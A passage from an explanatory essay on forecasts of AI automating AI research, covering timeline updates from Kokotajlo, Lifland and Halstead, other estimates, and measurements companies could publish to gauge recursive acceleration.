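Only three months earlier, in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported little change in their forecasts (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave only a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

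In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures during 2025 was about 65% as fast as the group's scenario predicted, and they later revised this to about 75%. The group's latest forecast extrapolates from a single company's acceleration, and most of the evidence for that acceleration is secret. The group published the forecast quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. It is a serious forecast by people who revise their views in public, but it has all the uncertainty of METR's estimate.

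Other forecasts vary widely, though they are about different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study that asked how likely it was that the growth of effective compute (training compute combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

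Mowshowitz points out that METR's result surprised even some specialists. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the specialists should have paid more attention to what the companies were already saying. But those statements were no substitute for an outside measurement, and METR's estimate itself has a wide range.

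### Measurements that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without revealing how their models work. The most important are the growth in algorithmic efficiency, the shares of research spending that go to people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The first two would let outsiders estimate r much more accurately. There are currently no public figures on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

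A company could measure σ by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that gives teams extra AI labour, or a survey of managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Such a survey should also ask about larger changes in labour. If labour and compute start out equally important, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 41% when σ is 1 and by 33% when it is 0.5, and managers who are guessing can't distinguish effects that close. Multiplying labour by ten multiplies effort by 3.2 in the first case and by 1.8 in the second.

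The most direct measurement would be a version of Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test inside a company, with similar teams using successive generations of model. If, over several generations and with compute held constant, research productivity rose by a larger percentage than the work required to develop each generation did, each improvement would be making the next one faster.
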